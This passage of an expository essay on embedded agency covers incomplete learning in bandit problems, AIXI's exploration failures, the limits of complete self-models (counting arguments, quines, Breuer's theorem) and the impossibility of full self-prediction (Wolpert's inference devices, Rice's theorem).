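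Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild introduced it to economics in 1974 with the problem of a seller who doesn't know how much customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this problem is often equivalent to a two-armed bandit, with prices in place of machines. Rothschild found that a seller who follows an optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Later economists extended the finding to sellers who can choose any price in a continuous range. Banks and Sundaram in 1992, and Brezzi and Lai in 2000, studied incomplete learning in more general bandit problems. Brezzi and Lai showed that an optimal player with a discount factor below one eventually settles on a single machine, which may not be the best one.

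All these results hold only when the option the agent favours reveals too little about the alternatives. If the safe machine had a screen showing other people's results on the risky one, the player could stop playing the risky machine and still find out the truth about it.

An agent can keep learning without lowering its score, however, if it doesn't discount future rewards and cares only about their average over an endless future. No finite run of losses affects that average. The agent can go back to a doubtful machine on pulls 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which takes up a share of its time that shrinks to zero but still lets it find out how good the machine is. Jacko describes a school of bandit research, going back to the mathematician Herbert Robbins, that puts complete learning first and the rewards earned along the way second.

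A patient agent can also learn too much. Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that, for machines that either win or lose, the optimal policy as the discount factor approaches one is to pull whichever machine has lost fewer times so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with more wins. A player who followed this rule for ever would never abandon either machine, because the current one always loses eventually and the other then gets another turn. If one machine loses 20% of the time and the other 40%, keeping their losses equal means spending a third of all pulls on the worse machine, even after the player has learned exactly how good both are.

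### Universal agents also give up

Even AIXI, an ideal learner that considers every computable world, can have worse long-run average performance than an agent that knew its world from the start. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, disproving a conjecture of Hutter's. His result also applies to any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

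*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has two buttons. The first always pays half a token. The second pays nothing until some unknown moment and one token per press after that, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts paying. At the start, the agent should try the second button, because there is a 25% chance that it already pays. Suppose the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever pay is now only 1 in 103. Even if one more press were certain to catch the change whenever it comes, that press would be worth at most about 0.455 tokens per step, against 0.5 for staying with the first button. So the agent never presses the second button again, and will miss the change if the button starts paying at step 5,000.

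The prior can make the problem much worse. The extreme case is the punishing prior from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic. Under this prior, AIXI believes that leaving the chosen policy leads to zero reward for ever. Experience can't change that belief, because the punishing world behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect as long as AIXI follows the policy. If the policy correctly predicts one bit in three, AIXI will keep getting a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any machine that gives any reward at all.

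AIXI still learns in these cases. Its forecasts of the rewards from its own policy become accurate, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong for ever. Leike and Hutter mention an exception. If the world is an ergodic Markov decision process, meaning that the agent can always get back to every situation it has left, and the agent's concern for the future stretches further and further ahead as it ages, then the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one. Mistakes are then never permanent, and in the long run experiments sacrifice almost no reward.

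### The price of exploring for ever

Since AIXI stops exploring too early, an obvious remedy is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such additions are meant to make the agent asymptotically optimal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of some class, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could get from its present position shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this happens only on average over time, which leaves room for occasional serious mistakes.

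Lattimore and Hutter proved that these goals are hard to meet, even in computable worlds without randomness. If a program fixes the agent's every action, one can build a world that runs the same program to compute the agent's next action, then gives no reward for that action and the maximum reward for any other. The agent therefore never earns any reward. This is another diagonal argument, and it shows that no such agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal. They also showed that no agent whose history fully determines its next action can be strongly asymptotically optimal, whether or not a program could run it.

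An agent can avoid the second result by exploring at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq, which sets out on exploratory expeditions at random, and more often when it expects to learn more from them. The chance of an expedition at any given moment falls towards zero, so Inq's expected reward can approach the optimum even though it never stops exploring. The proof requires that the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow as it ages. The paper leaves open whether an agent with a growing horizon could achieve the same.

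Cohen and colleagues then asked what happens to such an agent in a dangerous world. They first prove that it must try everything, again and again. Suppose it has jumped off a high wall five times, got poor results each time, and decided never to jump again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but in that world a sixth jump leads to maximum reward for ever. An agent that has to do well in every computable world can't ignore this one, so it must jump again. The same argument applies after every later jump. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings near-maximal reward for ever.

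The main theorem is that, with probability one, the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. If it keeps getting chances to do something that would destroy it with at least some fixed probability, it will take infinitely many of them, and one will eventually destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call losing the ability to destroy itself incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing most of its others. Asymptotic optimality doesn't rule out either outcome, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. If the agent is stuck in a state where every policy does equally well, anything it does is optimal.

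The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and an agent might do well for a very long time first. It also depends on the extreme requirement that the agent eventually master every computable world, including those that reward the six-hundredth jump. An engineer could reasonably settle for less. That makes AIXI's tendency to give up look better, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable behaviour. But the bad priors remain a problem, because an agent that explores too little may be stuck with whatever its designers believed.

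The paper proposes an agent called Mentee that leaves exploring to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. This guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor. One of the paper's authors told readers in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should get a person or some other trusted party to do it.

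### When to stop thinking

The same reasoning applies to an agent that has stopped observing and is only thinking, because Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds however an agent's beliefs change, as long as the agent trusts the process. Trusting it means, for example, that if the agent supposes it will end up 70% sure of something, then on that supposition it is already 70% sure of it. Ulysses did not trust the Sirens' song in this way. He expected it to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he was right to have himself tied to the mast.

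Further thought is therefore worthwhile for an agent that trusts its own thinking if it takes no time or energy, but for any physical agent it takes both. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action, valued by how much it is expected to improve the agent's eventual choice, minus the loss from delay. A chess program should stop analysing when nothing it could examine next is likely enough to change its move to justify the time on the clock.

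Suppose somebody offers an agent a ticket for 6 tokens that pays 10 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. The agent thinks even and odd are equally likely, so the ticket is worth 5 tokens to it and it should decline. If it calculated the digit first, it would buy the ticket only if the digit was even, and would then gain 4 tokens. It gives this a probability of one half, so the calculation is worth 2 tokens. If the computing time costs 3, the agent should decline the ticket without calculating the digit. It leaves this logical question open for the same reason that the agent at the slot machine left an empirical one open.

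But the agent also had to work out that the calculation was worth 2 tokens, which here took a line of arithmetic. In a harder case, estimating the value of a calculation may take as long as doing it, and the agent would first have to decide whether the estimate was worth making. That decision takes thought too, and so on without end. Barton Lipman studied this regress in 1991 and showed that, under certain conditions, the whole series of decisions can be treated as a single problem that has a solution. His result shows that the idea of an optimal amount of thinking can make sense, but it doesn't give an agent a quick way to find that amount.

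Skyrms also warns against applying Good's theorem one step at a time. If an agent can always get more free information and delay its choice, the theorem seems to support waiting at every step, but an agent that always waits will never act. The mistake is to judge each delay separately, when the theorem assumes that a choice will follow. Skyrms concludes that one has to evaluate a deliberation strategy as a whole, including the chance that it never reaches a decision, and one of his suggestions is a time limit.

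A rule such as "think for one minute, then act" ends the regress. Like the card for the slot machines, it moves the work of deciding to whoever wrote the rule. The writer may even be able to prove that the rule is the best one for a particular machine and task, but an agent that wanted to check this for itself would have to do the thinking the rule was meant to avoid.

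## Can an agent hold a complete description of itself?

An agent that checks its own rule for when to stop thinking has to think about itself. So does any embedded agent that tries to model its whole world in detail, because it is part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such an agent would need a model of itself as large as it is, and that no agent has room for one.

A self-model is the part of an agent that represents the agent itself. A complete self-model might not have to be large, since a short program can print a million digits and a small part of an agent could perhaps describe the whole agent in a similar way. A counting argument can settle whether this is possible.

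### Counting states

Suppose an agent's whole memory consists of 10 bits, so the memory can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states. The agent uses six of those bits to record its own state, which allows 2⁶ = 64 different records. Each record must therefore cover an average of 16 states, and the agent can't tell from its record which of them it is in.

A cleverer code won't help, because no code can turn 64 labels into 1,024. More memory won't help either. If the agent had a million bits and used all but one of them for the record, two states would still share each label on average. If the agent counted its entire memory as the record, each state would be its own label, but in that sense any object, such as a stone, is a complete description of itself.

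The agent can get around the problem by leaving most of its states unused. Suppose it does all its work in the other four bits and copies them into the record after every change, keeping the record's two spare bits at zero. The record then determines the contents of the whole memory. But only 16 of the 1,024 states ever occur once the copy is up to date, so the 10 bits hold only four bits of information. The description also becomes false if a fault flips one of the working bits, because the record stays the same. The agent could compare the copy with the original and store the result in a spare bit, but a fault could flip that bit too.

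### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved a similar result for physical systems in general. An observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

In what physicists call measurement from inside, one part of a system, the observer, measures the whole. Every state of the whole includes a state of the observer, which *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) calls the restriction of the whole's state. The observer's conclusions about the whole can depend only on this restriction. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the rest of the argument. If two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer is in the same state in both,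 so it must draw the same conclusion in both. One such pair is therefore enough to prove the theorem. In classical physics, such a pair exists because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, meaning that it takes fewer numbers to specify its state.

For example, the observer could be a camera, and the whole system could be the camera and its room. If moving a chair behind the camera changes nothing inside the camera, then the camera is in the same state for two different states of the whole system.

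The theorem concerns an agent's present state. An agent with enough blank memory can record a complete description of an earlier state, much as a hibernating laptop copies the contents of its working memory to its disk. But writing the record changes the agent, so the record doesn't describe the agent that now contains it. A separate, larger observer could store a complete description of the agent.

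Self-reference is another obstacle, besides size. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) uses a diagonal argument to show that every observer has some yes-or-no properties that it can't observe perfectly. Aerts assumes that an observer able to test for a property can also test for its opposite, by swapping "yes" and "no". An observer can't, for instance, correctly test itself for the property of displaying "no". A "yes" would be wrong because the observer isn't displaying "no", and a "no" would be wrong because it is. Anyone else can answer correctly by looking at the display.

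In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) derives another limit from the disturbance that measuring causes. If every measurement changes what it measures, an observer's reading of its own state is always out of date. In classical physics, the observer can make the disturbance as small as it likes, for example by using a very light instrument on a very heavy object, so the limit is not serious. Quantum physics sets a minimum disturbance, because any interaction exchanges at least one indivisible quantum.

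Even an observer with full access to its own state might not be able to learn everything about other objects. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies a toy world of classical particles in which the observer is also made of particles. In one version, the observer's record contains only its particles' positions, which are half of the information needed to describe its state. In another, the record is its entire state. Even the second kind of observer can learn at most half of the variables that describe another object if it starts with only partial information about the system it uses for measuring. What it can learn is also limited if its measurements have to be repeatable, giving the same result the second time. The toy world is fully deterministic, so these limits come from the interactions it allows and the information the observer starts with, not from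 chance.

### A program that prints itself

A program can hold a complete description of its own code. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own code.

A program can't print its own code just by quoting all of it. In the programming language Python, the command `print("hello")` prints the word "hello". To make it print the whole command, a programmer would have to put the whole command between the quotation marks. That makes the command longer, so the quoted text no longer matches it. Whatever the programmer puts there, the program will be longer than the text it quotes.

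The solution is to store a text once and use it twice. This works even in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. A Python program can do the same in two lines:

```
x = 'print("x =", repr(x)); print(x)'
print("x =", repr(x)); print(x)
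```

It works as follows:

1. The first line stores a text under the name `x`. The text is an exact copy of the second line.
2. The second line begins by printing "x =" and then `repr(x)`, which is the stored text with quotation marks around it. This reproduces the first line.
3. It then prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line.

The program contains a copy of its second line and instructions that turn this copy into the whole program, but it never contains a full copy of itself.

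A program can do more with its own code than print it. Instead of printing the two pieces, the second line could join them into one text and pass it to another procedure, such as one that counts the characters. The programmer only has to update the stored text to match. This is the idea behind the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable function f that takes a program and some further input, there is a program e that outputs f(e, y) on every input y. So if a computation can be carried out on the text of any program, some program can carry it out on its own text.

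Svozil uses the theorem to show that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. He adds that this is "no entitlement to omniscience", because having a program's code is not enough, in general, to predict what it will do.

### Code and state

The recursion theorem doesn't contradict the counting argument. A program's code is one fixed text, and its author can include a correct description of that code in the program. The counting argument concerns all the states the program's memory might be in while it runs, and a single built-in description can't be right about all of them.

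A self-printing program also doesn't inspect itself. Its description is correct only because the programmer made the two lines match. If somebody adds a comment to the end of the second line without updating the first, the program still prints the old code. This is the same error as in the 10-bit agent's record, which didn't include the flipped bit.

An agent can therefore know its code completely but not its whole current state, unless it gives up much of its memory, as the 10-bit agent did. This matters a lot for an agent that learns, because whatever it learns becomes part of its state. A neural network in training may run on a few hundred lines of code, while its state includes billions of weights. In principle, such an agent could recover its weights by rerunning its code on everything it had observed since the start, but storing those observations would also take up memory.

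### Royce's map of England

In 1899 the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined somebody levelling a patch of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The map is part of England, so it must include a picture of itself. That picture must include a smaller picture of the map, and so on for ever.

England is roughly 600 kilometres from north to south. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the map would be 600 metres long and its picture of itself 60 centimetres. The next picture would be 0.6 millimetres long, and two pictures later England would be only a few atoms long. A mapmaker working on real soil would have to stop there, so the map would not be perfect.

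The regress arises because the mapmaker needs a separate drawing for every level. Suppose the mapmaker instead replaces the picture of the map with the note "Here lies this map, at a scale of 1 to 1,000." The note covers every level, because anyone can use it to work out what the hundredth picture would look like. The self-printing program avoids a regress in much the same way, by containing a rule for producing the text it leaves out.

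The mapmaker could also save space by compressing the map. If a county consisted of ten thousand identical fields, one drawing of a field and the number of repeats would be enough. This works only if the landscape has a pattern, just as a short description exists for some states of a memory but not for most. The note about the map removes the infinite regress, but the mapmaker still has to draw the rest of England.

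### Can a process be aware of itself?

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, use a regress like Royce's to argue that no process can be aware of itself. They define being aware of something as observing it and having a predictive model of it. If a process were aware of itself, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end. They also assume that every process requires some minimum amount of computing resources, so a finite agent couldn't support an endless chain.

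The self-printing program is a counterexample to this reasoning. Its description covers the part of the program that does the describing, without needing a second description. The chain is endless only if each further level of awareness requires something new, like another drawing on the map.

The self-printing program arguably isn't aware by Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, since it doesn't observe itself or predict anything. A computer's task manager comes closer. It lists the programs that are running, including itself, and how much memory each one uses. A programmer could easily make it forecast its own memory use for the next minute too. This would be a very incomplete model, but Brcic and Yampolskiy describe awareness as involving a model simpler than the process.

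Their regress is more convincing if awareness has to keep up with every event. Suppose a program must make a separate log entry each time it writes to the disk, and the log is on the same disk. Every entry then requires another entry, so the log is never complete.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also conclude that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. Their proof, which they call a sketch, relies on the claim that no process can be aware of itself, so it has the same weakness. The counting argument is a better reason to believe a similar claim, that no agent can keep track of every detail of itself.

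### What physics leaves out of a self-model

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, argues that physics forces every self-model to be incomplete. A physical system can preserve only a finite number of different records, but its microstate, the exact state of all its parts, can vary continuously, or at least in far more ways. Many microstates therefore correspond to each record, and the system can't tell them apart. Fagan attributes the limit to this coarse-graining (treating many microstates as one) rather than to a logical paradox of the kind Gödel used.

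This is the counting argument applied to matter instead of bits, and it is sound. It also removes the loophole the 10-bit agent used. That agent could know the value of every bit in its memory, but not the position of every electron in the chip that stored those bits.

Fagan also argues that such a system can't fully predict its own future, because two microstates that share a record may later lead to different records. This happens in chaotic and noisy systems, but engineers design computers to prevent it. A logic gate treats a whole range of voltages as a 1 and pushes the voltage back towards a standard value, so small differences disappear. Fagan describes one such gate, the CMOS inverter, whose output is meaningful only once it has settled into a stable state. Two computers with the same bits and the same input will normally do the same thing, even if their electrons are in different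 places. Physics makes a computer's self-model incomplete, but the missing details seldom affect what the computer does.

### How much self-knowledge does an agent need?

An agent needs to distinguish two of its own states only if they call for different behaviour, now or later. If the 16 states that share a label all call for the same behaviour, the agent loses nothing by not knowing which of them it is in. A delivery robot deciding whether to recharge needs to know roughly how full its battery is, but not the state of every transistor.

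The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, supports this. It is about devices that keep another system in a desired condition. As Brcic and Yampolskiy explain it, the simplest optimal regulator must behave like a model of the system it controls. But the model is a homomorphic image, which can merge many states into one as long as it preserves the relevant relationships between them. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to regulators that are good enough but not optimal.

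*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) mentions a robot with a self-model of this kind, which Bongard, Zykov and Lipson presented in 2006. The robot kept inferring the shape of its own body and used the result to recover after damage. This required a model of its body, but not a complete model of the computer that did the inferring. Fagan suggests that such models are worth having because a system that stores a regularity and reuses it wastes less energy than one that works it out again each time.

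A more detailed self-model can even make an agent perform worse, because it takes up memory the agent could use for other things. In the 10-bit agent, each bit used for the record halves the number of states left for everything else.

A coarse self-model can leave out something important. If a robot's model of its body doesn't allow for a cracked joint, the robot may attribute its stumbling to a slippery floor and never find the real cause. Adding cracked joints to the model would fix this, though the model would still be far from complete. A fully optimised agent only has to do as well as any other policy available to it, and all those policies would have to run on the same limited memory. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out a fully optimised agent, even though it rules out one that can always tell exactly what state it is in.

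## Can an agent predict everything it will do?

An agent with an incomplete self-model might still know what it will do, because many details of its state never affect its behaviour. In a deterministic world, the laws and the present state fix everything that happens later, including the agent's own actions. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. This intellect is easiest to picture outside the world, like Alexei at his screen. An embedded agent's predictions, however, are events in the world they describe, so they can change what happens.

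### The contrary agent

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will flash next, the box flashes the other one. The box isn't random, and a beginner could build one, but nobody can enter a correct prediction.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) writes the puzzle as two equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action. The predictor must make P = A, but the contrary agent ensures A = not-P. Together these require P = not-P, which has no solution. More knowledge or a faster computer wouldn't help, because neither changes the equations.

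The predictor may still know exactly what will happen. If it enters "red" and writes "green" on paper that the box never receives, the written prediction is correct. The contrary agent therefore rules out only a correct prediction that is disclosed in time to an agent disposed to defy it. If the agent always does what it is told it will do, every prediction it is given is correct.

A prediction about an agent is harder to keep secret from that agent when the agent made the prediction itself. One part of the agent could store the prediction where the part that makes decisions can't read it, but then it would be hard to say that the agent as a whole knows what it will do.

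In 1965, Michael Scriven concluded from a version of this puzzle that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the puzzle has nothing to do with being human, since a simple computer program can also do the opposite of what is predicted. An observer outside the world could also predict both what the predictor will say and how the agent will defy it. This observer's prediction isn't an event in the world, so it can match the action without interfering with it. An embedded predictor has to meet an extra condition, that its prediction P equals the action A, when the laws of nature have already fixed both.

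Most predictions hardly affect their subject. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, an astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit can ignore the effect of the calculations on the planet. Predictions of elections and share prices can affect the outcome, because voters and traders react to them.

Ismael adds that an embedded predictor can't get all the information Laplace's intellect would need. Under relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so events far enough away may affect the predictor next year even though no signal from them has reached it yet. This limits how well an agent can predict its surroundings, and therefore its own reactions to them. But even a predictor that had all this information would fail to predict the box.

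### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper argued in 1950, before Scriven, that even in classical physics a machine can't fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers divide his case into three arguments. Two are that a predictor can't describe its own act of describing and that it can't hold enough information about itself, which are limits like those in the last section. The third uses Gödel's work on what formal systems can't prove. Popper argued that if a computer will later be asked whether the information it then holds is consistent, it can't predict whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers object that a better machine could respond to all mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

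Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. Suppose a scientist examines a diner's brain and correctly predicts that the diner will order tea if they don't hear the prediction. If the diner does hear and believe it, their brain changes, and the prediction may no longer follow.

According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. They rightly find this implausible. If nobody tells the diner about the prediction and the diner orders tea as predicted, the prediction was true, even if telling the diner would have made it false.

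A predictor can also allow for the effect of its own prediction. Suppose 900 drivers would cross a bridge without a traffic forecast, and a published forecast deters one driver for every two cars it predicts. A forecast of 600 deters 300 drivers and leaves 600, so it is correct. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises MacKay for overlooking this possibility, which engineers already use in control theory. The box with two lights allows no such middle value, although a prediction stated as a probability can sometimes provide one.

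### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert also proved a more general result, which covers any device that predicts, observes or remembers things about a world that contains it. This result doesn't depend on there being an agent that defies predictions.

The starting point is the set of all possible histories of the world, each running from beginning to end. A device consists of two functions on this set:

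- The setup function gives the device's setup in each history, such as its program, its data and the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function gives the device's answer in each history, which is either "yes" or "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

A quantity is anything else that a history determines, such as the weather at noon tomorrow. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is this the value?" The answer must be correct in every history with that setup.

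Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. Here the quantity is the state of the sky:

| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is it cloudy?" in both of that setup's histories, a and c. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Is it clear?" in that setup's only history, b. The device therefore infers the state of the sky.

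This definition is easy to meet, so failing to meet it is a serious limitation. With setup 2, for example, the device always answers "no", and it is right only because that setup never occurs when the sky is clear. Wolpert also notes that a device can meet the definition without having any information about which question it is answering.

No device can infer every quantity, because none can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion 'no'?" But if it answers "yes", its conclusion is "yes", and if it answers "no", its conclusion is "no", so either answer is wrong, as it was for Aerts's observer in the last section.

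The proof assumes only that each history determines the device's answer and that the answer is "yes" or "no". It doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or any other physics. The device would fail even if it could solve the halting problem, had the correct answer in its program, or answered after the event.

### Is the impossible question a fair one?

Wolpert shows how to make the seemingly contrived quantity in this proof look like an ordinary question about the future. We first use the laws of physics to calculate all the states the world could be in at noon if the device displays "yes" at eleven. Then, at ten, we ask the device whether the world will be outside this set of states at noon. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, this amounts to asking whether the device will display "no" at eleven.

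Wolpert concedes that such limits often don't matter, because people usually want to predict particular things. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. The theorem therefore shows that each device has its own quantity that it can't infer, but it doesn't identify any fact that is unpredictable for all of them.

The theorem also depends on requiring a device to answer every form of the question. If somebody asks "Is your conclusion 'yes'?", the device will be right whichever answer it gives, because either answer makes itself true. Only the negative form, "Is your conclusion 'no'?", guarantees a wrong answer. Similarly, a person can't give a correct yes-or-no answer to "Are you about to say no?", but could write down "I am going to say no" and then say no. The theorem limits what a device can correctly report through a given answer, but doesn't prove that the device can't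 know what it will do. If we counted the written note as the device's conclusion instead, the device couldn't correctly answer a new question about the note.

### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert's result about pairs of devices is less artificial, because the quantity one device fails to infer is another device's answer. No two devices can infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

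We can call the devices Alice and Bob. If Alice can infer Bob's conclusion, some setup guarantees her a correct answer to "Will Bob say yes?" With this setup, her answer always matches his. If Bob can infer Alice's conclusion, some setup guarantees him a correct answer to "Will Alice say no?" With this setup, his answer is always the opposite of hers. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where their answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

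One device may still be able to infer the other. In any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. Two devices that aren't distinguishable can sometimes infer each other, because the setup of one restricts the setup of the other.

Wolpert also considers devices that are only right some of the time. A device's accuracy is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, averaged over the positive and negative questions with the best setup for each. A perfect device scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. If Alice and Bob have two setups each and all four combinations are equally likely, the product of their accuracies at predicting each other can't exceed 1/4. Both could score 1/2 by being right 75% of the time. If Alice is always right about Bob, he can do no better than a coin toss at predicting her.

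### What an agent's code reveals

Wolpert's devices need not be computers, but Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies specifically to programs. It implies that although a program can have a complete copy of its own code, as the last section explained, this isn't enough, in general, to work out how the program will behave.

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

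For example, suppose a test called R could determine from any program's code whether the program will ever print "yes". Someone could then write a contrary program that obtains its own code, as the recursion theorem allows, and runs R on it. If R reports that the contrary program will print "yes", the program stops without printing anything. Otherwise it prints "yes". Either way, R is wrong about this program. The same trick works for any other property covered by the theorem. If R reports that the contrary program has the property, the program copies the behaviour of one that lacks it, and vice versa.

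The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but many programs are easy to predict, such as one that only prints "hello" or one that runs a thermostat. The theorem also assumes no limit on how long a program may run. If an agent has to act within a million steps, anyone with its code and inputs can find out what it will do by running it for a million steps. Prediction is then always possible, but it may take too long to be useful.

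### Can prediction be faster than deciding?

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) adapts a 1965 proof by the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns to show that a general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Lloyd considers programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit that depends on the lengths of the program and the question. If a program hasn't answered by then, Lloyd counts its answer as "no".

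Suppose a general method could predict any such program's answer within the same limit. Somebody could then write a contrary program that takes a program's code as its question, predicts what that program would answer when given its own code, and gives the opposite answer. When given its own code, the contrary program would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no general method can always predict the answer within the limit. A slower method exists, and Hartmanis and Stearns showed that the number of steps it needs grows roughly as the square of the limit.

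Lloyd's proof supports the claim that any method for predicting every program must be slow for some of them. He draws a broader conclusion, that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, and suggests that this is why people feel free. But some decisions can be predicted with less work than the agent does to make them. Suppose an agent adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, and turns left if the total is even. Anyone who knows the formula for such sums, including the agent, can quickly find that the total is 500,000,500,000 and predict a left turn. Lloyd gives the everyday example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he would study the menu for a long time and always order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

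An agent that had found such a shortcut could use it to decide as well as to predict. If time is valuable, a fully optimised agent would do this whenever the time saved was worth the effort, so it should have few useful shortcuts left for predicting its own decisions. It could still make rough guesses about them, much as Lloyd's wife did.

Ismael objects that speed is irrelevant, because an agent that could quickly simulate its decision could use the result to do the opposite. The objection holds for an agent disposed to defy its own predictions. But an agent without that disposition may still lack a fast way to simulate its decision, so Lloyd's argument covers cases that Ismael's doesn't.

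Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, also think that speed is the wrong test of free will. They imagine a computer, sealed in a safe, that simulates a cook named John to predict what he will make for breakfast. John's freedom to choose can't depend on whether the simulation finishes before breakfast. They suggest asking instead whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts to get the right answer. They conjecture, without proof, that successful prediction usually requires this kind of step-by-step simulation. Speed does matter to an agent making plans, because a prediction of breakfast can't help with the shopping if it arrives after the meal.

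### Predicting how far one can predict

An agent that can't predict everything might at least work out how far ahead its predictions are reliable. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can do this for every environment. The argument combines Gödel's incompleteness theorems with chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially in some systems. For a chaotic system, Ganguly gives the limit of reliable prediction as:

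T = (1/λ) × log(δ / Cε)

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the agent can tolerate, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. If errors grow tenfold every day and the agent can tolerate an error a million times the initial one, its predictions are useful for six days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only three days.

This part is standard, and Ganguly claims no new results about chaos or incompleteness on their own. The new claim is that an agent can't, in general, compute its own limit. Ganguly only sketches a proof, asserting a connection with the halting problem without showing how an agent that could compute its limit could solve that problem. Chaos seems to make this harder to show. An agent that knows the constants in the formula also knows a date by which its predictions must fail, so it doesn't face the endless search that makes the halting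 problem unsolvable.

Another step in the sketch is that there are infinitely many possible agents, so for at least one of them there must be a true statement about its predictions that it can't prove. This doesn't follow, because an infinite set can lack a given kind of member, as the even numbers include no odd ones. The conclusion may still be true, since Rice's theorem makes it plausible that no general method can check every predictor. But the paper doesn't establish it, or show that chaos and incompleteness together impose a limit that neither imposes alone.

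### Predicting by deciding

An agent that doesn't resist its own predictions can easily make them come true. Ismael imagines asking a machine what answer is about to appear on its screen. Whatever it displays will be correct, so it can display whichever answer has the consequences it prefers. Ismael argues that decisions work the same way. A person who wonders whether to go for a walk can settle the question by deciding to go, and the decision is then good evidence about what will happen. Waiting to see what they will decide doesn't usually help, because they have to make the decision before they can observe it.

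This kind of prediction is only as reliable as the agent's control over its actions. Someone who decides to raise a hand can be almost certain of doing it within a second, but someone who decides to exercise all month should be less confident. Ismael suggests treating the decision as free and then asking how likely the action is, given that decision.

Deciding also doesn't show an agent what it would have chosen before it had thought the matter through. If the best choice depends on something the agent has yet to observe, an agent that decides now in order to predict its choice has to ignore that observation. The slot-machine player in the first section could predict all three pulls by deciding on them beforehand, but would win less on average than by following the card. A player who follows the card can predict, before the first pull, only that the second is equally likely to be on A or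 B.

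## How can an agent hold consistent beliefs about its own behaviour?

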